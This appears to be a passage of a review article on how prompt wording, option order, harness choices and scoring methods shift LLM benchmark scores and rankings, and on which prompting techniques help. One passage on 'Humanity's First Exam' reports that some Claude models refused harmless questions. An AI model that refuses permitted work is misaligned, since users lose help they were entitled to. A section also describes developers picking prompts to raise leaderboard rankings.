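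The models' rankings also changed with the wording. In one of the reasoning tasks, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one wording and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues picked that pair of wordings because the two rankings disagreed so strongly. They measured agreement across all the wordings of a task with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and approaches 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for the simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 for the reasoning tasks. Testing these models with one wording would therefore have revealed something about their order on the reasoning tasks, but much less on the simple ones. The researchers had chosen the simple tasks on which earlier models did worst, so easier tasks might have given steadier rankings.

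For the OpenAI models, a benchmark's original instructions gave a higher score than the average rewording in 72.5% of cases. A user who words the request differently can therefore expect a somewhat lower score than the published one.

### Order of options and examples

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* compares the effects of seven kinds of prompt change on the same questions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from four open families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, and on three surveys of political views and values. They switched off random sampling so only the prompt could change a model's answers.

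They measured consistency, not accuracy. For each question they took the most common answer and calculated the share of versions that produced it. If a model chose B in three of four versions, its consistency was 0.75. The averages were:

| Change | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Option labels (such as numbers for letters) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
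| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Rephrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing how the options appeared affected consistency far more than changing the wording did. A model that always chose the first of four options, whatever it contained, would have a consistency of 0.25 when the options were rotated through all four positions. Consistency on belief-style questions was 0.328, not far above that.

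The figure for option order may exaggerate how much order matters, though. A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears, and models from these families can answer many such questions. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted unusual labels back to the original letters, but are less clear about how they matched answers after shuffling the options. If they compared letters instead of the options' content, a model that chose the same content every time would look inconsistent. The rows for wording and spelling do not have this problem.

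Belief-style questions were less stable than factual ones under every kind of change. Researchers have used surveys of such questions to describe a model's political leanings or to say which human population it resembles. Unlike factual tests, these surveys have no answer key for checking whether a new layout has caused errors, so a researcher who uses only one version may mistake an effect of the layout for a political view.

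Shuffling the answer options can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models on benchmarks for hallucination, meaning false statements that sound plausible. On one of these, a set of medical exam questions called Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right whatever the order of the options, with a standard deviation under half a percentage point. Yet it changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions. Its score held steady because, with each new order, the answers it newly got right and newly got wrong roughly cancelled out.

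Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT as the base version, but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions when the options were reordered. The two models would look equally good on a leaderboard, but their mistakes call for different precautions. In one question, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease and the model has to choose a treatment. The base version gave different answers as the options moved, so asking again with the options reordered could have exposed its uncertainty. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A user would need an outside source to catch that mistake, because asking again would not have revealed it.

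In the same experiments, the researchers changed only the order of the solved examples for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The largest model of each family changed its answer on 17% to 23% of the questions, while its accuracy typically moved by about one point. Shuffling the answer options on Med-HALT changed more of the answers, 31% to 60%, but the questions differ too. Models tend to repeat popular misconceptions whatever the prompt, whereas on Med-HALT they seem to have been guessing much of the time.

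A question counts toward these percentages if the answers to any two versions differ, so the percentages rise as researchers add versions. Ganesh and colleagues also used a more lenient test, which counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. Even by that standard, models consistently got only about 15% to 20% of questions right on benchmarks where their accuracy was 25% to 30%.

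When the researchers connected models to a search of Wikipedia, more answers became consistently right. But the search added a new source of inconsistency, because a rephrased question could bring up a different document. Some answers that had been consistently wrong now changed with the wording.

### Choosing a prompt to climb a leaderboard

If rankings depend on the prompt, a developer can improve a model's ranking by choosing the prompt well. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how large this improvement could be for embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and search engines use them to find relevant documents. Many accept a short instruction that describes the task. The standard leaderboard tests each model with one instruction per task and lets developers supply their own.

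One study tested six small models on 11 datasets, with about 40 instructions for each dataset. Any of the six could rank first when it was given its best instruction for every dataset and the other five were given their worst. This included bge-small, which ranked last with the default instructions.

No real leaderboard works like that, because developers do not control their rivals' prompts. The arrangement shows the most anyone could gain, for instance when a company runs its own comparison of its model with others. When the rivals kept their default instructions, the gains were smaller, and bge-large rose from fifth place to third. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best instruction on the same questions they used for the ranking, and some of the advantage might disappear on new questions.

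Most of the models' published scores were above the median score across the instructions tested. We would expect this if developers tried a few instructions and reported the one that worked best, which they could do without intending to deceive. On some datasets, however, the BGE models' published scores were far below what an ordinary instruction produced, so the default instruction can also make a model look worse than it is.

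### Average, worst-case and all-variants-correct scores

Once researchers have tested a model with several versions of a prompt, they have to combine the results. Suppose a model answers five questions, each in four wordings:

| Wording | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
| Second | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 80% |
| Third | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
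| Fourth | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 60% |

- The average score is the mean of the last column, or 75%. It predicts how someone will do on average if they pick one of these wordings at random.
- The worst-case score is the lowest figure in that column, 60%. It applies to someone who has had the bad luck to build a product around the fourth wording.
- The all-variants-correct score is the share of questions with a tick in every row. Only Q1 and Q2 qualify, so it is 40%.

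The all-variants-correct score can't be higher than the worst-case score, because any question the model gets right in every wording also counts under the worst one. It is usually much lower, because the model misses different questions in different wordings. If the model had also got Q4 right in the fourth wording, all four wordings would have the same 80% score, but the all-variants-correct score would still be 40%. Ganesh and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions.

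Comparing models by their average score across wordings instead of their best score can change which model looks best. On Mizrahi and colleagues' rhyming task, Falcon-7B Instruct scored 74% with its best wording, tying for first among the 16 models, but averaged only 17%. A company that can test hundreds of wordings and keep the best one might reasonably choose this model, but a person typing their own requests would be disappointed.

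If a model must answer every version of a question correctly to get credit, its score falls as the number of versions grows, even if its accuracy on each version stays the same. A model with a 99% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of its other answers, would get all four versions right 96% of the time, but all 16 right only 85% of the time. These scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions.

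### Small changes to instructions in newer models

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models of different ages and sizes with the same prompts, so generations can be compared. It added nine variants to each of the 541 instructions in IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether a model complied, for example, with a request for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. Three variants rephrased the instruction, three added a harmless extra requirement, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs, and three altered the task or the requirement, for instance by asking for around 450 words instead. A model got credit for an instruction only if it met the requirement in every version, using the altered requirement where there was one.

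The table compares a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5, the most reliable model in the test, which OpenAI released in 2025.

| Versions the model had to get right | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| Original and three with an extra requirement | 41.0% | 86.5% |
| Original and three with an altered task or requirement | 37.8% | 88.7% |
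| All ten | 27.9% | 78.4% |

Sensitivity to wording has shrunk. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed at least one of three rephrasings for 21% of the instructions it followed in their original form (1 − 48.4/61.6), compared with 6% for GPT-5. The larger drop from 95.9% to 78.4% is not directly comparable, because it covers ten versions instead of four, and six of the nine variants change what the prompt asks for. Writing about 450 words is also harder than writing at least 400, because an answer can be too long.

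Models that were more accurate on the original instructions were not always more reliable. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the originals but seventh when models had to get all ten versions of an instruction right. Newer models generally did better. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got all ten versions right for 71.0% of the instructions, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B.

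The evidence on layout and the order of options is less direct, because the experiments described above used older or smaller models and don't show how much the best current ones would change their answers. Stanford HAI estimates that the prompt moves MMLU-Pro scores by around two points, which suggests that the effect on total scores is now usually small. But individual answers can change even when the total stays about the same, as the medical questions showed.

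### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. In one task, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that, for example, change names, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture. The variants test the same skill but may have different answers, so they are a looser kind of repetition than rewording.

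The researchers ran every prompt six times to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers in all. If c of the six replies to a prompt are right, the chance that four of the six, drawn at random, are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four prompts. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 replies to a family gets 5/15, or 33%, for the prompt with the mistake and 100% for the other three. Its score for the family is therefore 33%, although 96% of its replies were right.

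| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

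The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by under seven points on a single try and by 29 on the stricter measure. Refusals accounted for about four points of its shortfall on the stricter measure. Anthropic's models sometimes refused harmless questions, and the researchers counted those refusals as failures.

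Only part of the lost reliability comes from changing the question. Averaged over the models, about half of the loss came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs. The rest came from prompts that it got right in some runs and wrong in others, which means a model can fail on the same prompt it has just answered correctly.

The models seldom lacked the basic skill altogether. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four prompts. Failing one prompt was also a weak predictor of failing the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures had been independent across prompts, it would have scored about 77% on the stricter measure, close to its actual 80.5%.

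However, different models often did poorly on the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. That variant was probably harder for current models in general, even though reviewers had judged the family consistent and unambiguous.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question or variant only if at least one model from a test panel got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results were released after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them directly. It still favours the kinds of task that models tend to get wrong.

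Human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt, less than the best models. Nobody tested them on all four versions or repeatedly, so the 86% also does not show that models do worse than people.

Having a model reason for longer made it much more consistent on text and symbols, but barely helped with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

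Visual consistency is nevertheless improving with new models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the visual tasks, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, so it would get at least one of 16 tries wrong in about one in ten families of visual questions.

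## Does the change come from the model, the scoring or chance?

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark with one prompt and 64% with another. The model may have handled the second prompt worse. It may also have answered just as well, but in a form that the harness misread or that the scoring method penalises. Or the difference may be chance, because outputs are usually partly random and the score might have moved by six points with the same prompt. Each explanation calls for a different test:

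| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model would have given another answer on a second run | Run each prompt several times, and compare the gap between prompts with the gap between identical runs |
| Scoring | The model writes "the third one" and the harness wants "C" | Keep the same outputs and mark them again, by hand or with a more tolerant method |
| Model | The model chooses Paris under one prompt and Rome under the other | See what difference remains after the other two tests |

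A change in score can also come from both the model and the scoring, when a prompt leads the model to answer in a format that the harness cannot use. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, gives a small but extreme example. A version of Qwen3-32B that the developers had trained for the task had to choose one of five verdicts. It got 8 of 11 cases right with the application's own prompt and none with a generic one. Under the generic prompt, the models tested gave verdicts that were not among the five, such as "delay_release". The prompt changed the model's behaviour, but the 0% is weak evidence about its judgment.

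### Chance

Evaluators can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable next token, though tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change an output. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested models that mark other models' outputs, running identical prompts five times at a temperature just above zero. About 90% of the verdicts matched. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the result was 0.89. It fell to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting for everyday use.

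Random variation matters most on short tests. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three evaluations of each model on 30 competition mathematics questions. One model scored 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2%, although each score averaged 32 answers per question. Across the models tested, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points. If the 32 answers are independent, the standard deviation with only one answer per question would be √32 (about 5.7) times as large, or 4 to 7 points. A six-point gap between two prompts on a single run could therefore easily be chance.

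More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is largest when the model is right half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Repeated runs average out this variance, but not the variance between questions, which depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. On one coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow a typical model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Repetition is more useful for comparing two prompts on the same questions, because much of the variance between questions cancels out.

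Repeating the original prompt also shows how much variation to expect without any rewording. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, researchers had a model extract small flaws from reviews of 30 papers. The flaws it found with the original prompt and with a paraphrase had an overlap of 0.75. Two runs of the original prompt had an overlap of only 0.68, so the differences between the original and the paraphrase need not come from the rewording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to differences between runs of the same model with the same prompt.

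Chance cannot explain the largest effects of layout and wording, though, because swings of 50 points are too big and several of the experiments used no random sampling.

### 26 ways to run the same test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) removed random sampling and varied only the harness. Twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 four-option questions. The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA.

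All 26 configurations were of a kind that evaluators use. In 24 of them, the model generated an answer and a program searched it for a letter or number. Each of these 24 combined one of four prompt templates with one of six orders of the options. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the harness computed the average log probability per token of each option's text and chose the option with the highest average.

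The top model, gemma4-31b, scored between 30.6% and 88.6%. It scored 88.0% in the main comparison, which used the first template below with the options in their original order.

| Template | gemma4-31b | First place among the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Options marked "A.", answer with the letter only | 87.3–88.6% | gemma4-31b in all six orders |
| Options marked "(A)" | 81.5–82.5% | gemma4-31b in all six orders |
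| Options marked "A)", with an instruction to read carefully | 74.2–75.2% | gemma4-31b in four orders, qwen3-14b in two |
| Options marked "1.", answer with a number | At most 52.5% in one order | qwen3-14b in all six orders, with 60.1–62.8% |
| Likelihood scoring | Ninth and tenth place | llama3.3-70b once, mixtral-8x7b once |

The two wins under likelihood scoring were by one and three questions, so they are practically ties. The switch from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b is much less likely to be due to chance, since qwen3-14b won by at least 91 questions whenever the options had numbers. Mixtral-8x7b, which tied for the lead under likelihood scoring, came 11th of 12 in the main comparison. On average, changing the configuration reversed the order of 29% of model pairs.

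Parupudi then asked which questions produced the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. A question counted as stable for a model if the model got it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Neighbouring models were tied or almost tied on the questions that were stable for both. Unstable questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap, and Parupudi concluded that the stable questions do not support the ranking.

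That figure doesn't show that the gaps come from the harness, because almost every question was unstable. The average pair of neighbours had only about 154 stable questions in common, or 4% of the test. The other 96% would account for about 96% of the gap even if the gap were spread evenly over all questions. The few stable questions are also likely to be very easy or very hard, and such questions seldom separate two models. The changes in first place are better evidence that the ranking depends on the harness.

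### Does scoring matter most?

Parupudi varied the option order, the prompt template and the scoring method one at a time, and counted the questions that a model got right in every version. On average, models got 60% of the questions right in all six option orders, 40% with all four templates, and 31% under all three scoring configurations (the generated answer and the two likelihood versions). Parupudi concluded that the scoring method matters most.

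But the two likelihood configurations also change the prompt, showing the model the question without the answer options. For a question such as "Which of these animals is a mammal?", the harness checks how probable "bat" is as the next word, without showing the model the list of animals. Both the scoring method and the prompt therefore changed when the score dropped to 31%, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

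Most of the 58-point range remains even without likelihood scoring. Among the 24 configurations that generate answers, gemma4-31b's best score was 88.6% and its worst was at most 52.5%, a range of at least 36 points.

Even those 36 points may not all come from the model. The harness cut each reply off after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no valid letter or number. A model that began with a sentence of explanation could fail without giving its answer. For the letter templates, the harness also converted the reply to capitals and looked for a standalone A, B, C or D, so it would have read "This is a question about…" as choice A. Parupudi's results do not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, although the published data include a count of replies the harness could not read.

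The effect of option order is easier to attribute to the model, because the harness parsed the replies the same way each time. With the first template, gemma4-31b's total score stayed within 1.3 points across the six orders. The model got 88.0% of questions right in the original order but only 80.3% right in all six. For llama3.2-3b, the smallest model, the same figures were 54.7% and 29.4%.

A fairer test of the scoring method would list the options every time and read the answer both from the generated text and from the probabilities of the four letters. Two of the MMLU harnesses described earlier came close to this and gave LLaMA-65B almost identical scores. The third, which scored the full text of each option, gave it a much lower score. So scoring by probabilities doesn't necessarily lower a score, and the result depends a lot on which probabilities the harness compares.

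### The case that sensitivity is mostly a scoring error

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, without random sampling. They scored the multiple-choice questions by likelihood and used programs to extract or compare answers on two of the other benchmarks. Then they had a language model judge whether each generated answer matched the answer key.

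With likelihood scoring, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the model averaged about 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the low scores probably occurred because likelihood scoring failed to capture the model's answers.

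Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 of one model's answers per benchmark (50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates). The table shows how well the templates agreed on the ranking of models (1 means the same ranking every time) and how often people gave all 12 answers to a question the same mark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, original scoring | Ranking agreement, AI judge | Same mark under all 12 templates |
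|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The standard scoring method for NarrativeQA counts the words an answer shares with the key, so a model that answers "Fifty years" gets half credit if the key says "50 years". A prompt that leads the model to write the number in digits would raise its score without improving the answer. MATH did not have this problem because its scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. The rankings on MATH were equally stable whether the program or an AI judge did the scoring, so reliable scoring does not require an AI judge.

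On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the experiment has the same weakness as Parupudi's. Likelihood scoring does not use the model's written answer, so switching to a judge changes what is marked as well as how it is marked. The researchers compared two ways of marking written answers only on NarrativeQA and MATH.

Hua and colleagues read the last column as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness, but it is also the best evidence against that conclusion. When people marked the answers, correctness still changed with the template on 48% of the GPQA questions and 27% of the questions overall. A rigid harness cannot explain those changes. They mostly cancelled out in the total score, much as in the medical questions described earlier. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that rephrasing questions changed individual answers considerably while average accuracy stayed fairly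 stable. Better scoring therefore removes much of the movement in total scores but not in individual answers.

### Judges react to wording too

When a model is the judge, the wording of its prompt can also affect the result. Subasic and colleagues wrote five equivalent prompts for each kind of judging task and gave them to five models. Agreement between the five prompts averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 for repeated runs of the same prompt. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

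Judges were more consistent when the task left less room for opinion. Agreement was 0.28 for rating the overall quality of an answer from 1 to 10, 0.47 for rating correctness against a known answer, and 0.69 for checking whether an answer followed from the evidence provided. One model, GPT-oss-120B, reached 0.85 on correctness.

This weakens the case for judges in general more than it weakens Hua and colleagues' results. Their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the key, whereas Subasic and colleagues' correctness judges used a five-point scale, which allows more disagreement. Hua and colleagues' judge also agreed closely with people, and a second judge model gave nearly the same scores. However, Hua and colleagues did not test whether rewording the judge's prompt changed its verdicts.

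Adding more prompts or runs does not correct a faulty scoring method, because the same fault affects every run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats the scoring method separately from wording and randomness, whose effects researchers can average out.

### Why would a model react to wording?

Some changes do come from the model, and researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens inside it.

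Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function. At each layer of the network, the model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, h. Two equivalent prompts have slightly different lists, and Δh is the difference between them. The gradient measures how strongly the log probability of the correct next token responds to small changes in h. For small differences, this gives an approximate upper limit:

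|change in log probability| ≤ size of gradient × size of Δh

If a model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same numbers, Δh would be close to zero and the answer could barely change. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through much of its depth, but in language models, equivalent prompts moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the size of Δh grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit low.

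They then intervened partway through processing one prompt, replacing the model's internal numbers with those from an equivalent prompt. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. The drop to 0.73 means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2 instead of about 12.

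The intervention confirms that these internal differences carry the effect to the output. Some of the reduction is built in, however, because a later replacement copies more of the other prompt's finished computation. The actual change can also be small even when its upper limit is high. The formula is an approximation for small differences and may not hold when Δh is as large as 70. The experiments covered 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, many of them old, and tested only one next token. They show how a difference in wording travels through the network, but not why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart.

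Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how combinations of words contribute to an answer. One of their examples is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, which neither word conveys alone. To find the effect of such a pair, they mask words and compare the model's score for the correct answer:

effect of the pair = score with both − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither

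They extend this to larger combinations and check how the effects change after minor changes to the template, such as "Answers" becoming "ANSWERS". They measure the average change in an effect relative to its size. This is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if an effect triples and 2 if it reverses direction. Across 50 open models it ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the steadiest model changed a lot internally. In the examples they studied, 60% to 80% of the important effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

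Models were less sensitive when they were trained to follow instructions, were larger, used the whole network for every token instead of selected parts, or were given prompts with solved examples. In all four cases, the improvement came mainly from the effects of combinations of a few words. The effects of larger combinations were the most sensitive and improved little.

The formula defines the effects so that they add up exactly to the score of any function, so the exact sum does not prove that the model reasons in these combinations. The largest 3% to 5% of the effects nearly reproduce the model's output, which is better evidence. The method also assumes that the model's response to a sentence with masked words shows how it handles the full sentence. Internal changes that leave the answer intact may be a sign of future errors, but they are not errors themselves.

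A third explanation is that a prompt affects how the model interprets its task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Mistral 7B recognised 19% of the contradictions with a neutral prompt, 45% with a prompt that emphasised contradiction, and 1% with one that emphasised uncertainty. In a second experiment, on checking claims against evidence, a prompt that emphasised refutation raised the share of false claims Mistral identified from 11% to 30%, but lowered the share of true claims it confirmed from 71% to 38%. A third experiment, on questions that require combining several facts, found only weak and inconsistent effects.

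These prompts differed in meaning as well as wording, and a person told to look for contradictions would probably find more of them too. The results show that models respond to emphasis, but not that a colon or a near-synonym changes the task a model infers. Testing that would require several paraphrases of each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave it to future work.

Qin and colleagues' results on solved examples offer some indirect support. For most models, sensitivity fell most when the prompt went from no examples to one, as we would expect if the example made the task clear. But an example also shows the model which format to use, so it could reduce sensitivity even if the model already understood the task.

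## Which deliberate prompting techniques help, and what do they cost?

People often try to get better answers by adding to the prompt a request to think step by step, a few solved examples, an expert role, a "please" or a threat. Asking for step-by-step reasoning once brought large gains, but current models mostly reason without being asked. Roles, tone and threats have small or unpredictable effects on accuracy, and some make answers much longer.

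Advice on these techniques is more plentiful than evidence. Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, reviewed over 150 papers and company guides and sorted the advice into 21 properties of a prompt. They then counted the papers that support each property for different kinds of task. Six of the 21 show how uneven the support is:

| Property | Everyday chat | Reasoning and question answering | Text generation |
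|---|---|---|---|
| Includes examples | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Breaks the task into steps | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Offers rewards or feedback | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tells the model to check itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Balances facts with creativity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the support for examples and steps comes from questions with an answer key rather than the open-ended requests people make in chat. The counts include only papers that favour a technique, so one that worked in two studies and failed in ten would show a 2. Do and colleagues also ran their own experiments on reasoning tasks and found that improving one property of a prompt often helped more than improving several at once.

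### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do more before answering if it writes out the steps first. Each step also becomes part of the text it works from. Two 2022 papers made this technique popular, one by giving models worked solutions to imitate and the other by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using three small open models. Mathstral is specialised in maths. The other two are general models, and Qwen2.5 is the better of them at reasoning. The last two rows give the best result for any number of examples.

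| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| With solutions from the benchmark as examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| With the model's own solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gave an answer first and justified it afterward. It added only about two points for the other two models, which usually wrote out their steps without it.

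*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in larger models. Researchers usually measure the gain from step-by-step prompting against a direct answer, but in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On two maths benchmarks, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long replies contained real reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers had to write the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

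They also tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, on competition maths with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Step-by-step prompting raised its score by 16.0 points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for the result alone. It had written long replies to 79% of those requests. If long replies are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short replies are as accurate as forced ones, then:

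gain over requested answers = (1 − share of long replies) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Reasoning still raised the model's score by about 16 points, but asking for it added little.

Developers have since trained models by trial and error to reason through a problem before replying, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch this off. Many models have an effort setting instead, and OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chip design. Asking such a model to reason step by step is mostly redundant and may worsen its answers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a significant drop in reasoning models' performance on psychology tasks when researchers added step-by-step prompts. But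 where a model chooses its own effort, the guide reports more consistent results from telling it to "think hard". In one counting task, ChatGPT-5 reached the right answer after thinking for about 400 seconds.

The benefit also depends on the task. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompting raised the typical model's score by only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

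### Giving solved examples

Examples seem to work mainly by showing the model which task it faces, not by teaching it new facts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) traces this to earlier researchers who called examples "locative" signals. That idea would explain why examples helped GPT-3 on MMLU but matter less for a model that already recognises the task.

Examples in the prompt can also make a capable model perform worse. In Pushkin and colleagues' table, examples from the benchmark lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Examples that Mathstral had written itself caused no such drop, probably because the benchmark's solutions imposed an unfamiliar style. The experiment covers only small models and one benchmark, but examples of this kind are a standard way to test new models. An evaluator who gives every model the same examples may underrate some models, which is one argument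 for optimising each model's prompts separately.

Part of the measured drop can come from the scoring method. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the benchmark's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers instead asked the model for its final number.

Examples that show only answers can stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Ariel and colleagues put five questions with only their final answers before each GSM8K problem. The share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When they forced all replies to be short, adding the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples helped, but the models lost more accuracy by no longer writing out their reasoning.

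### Assigning an expert role

A prompt that begins "You are an experienced cardiologist" may steer a model towards the vocabulary, priorities and level of detail of cardiologists' writing, but it cannot give the model medical knowledge it lacks.

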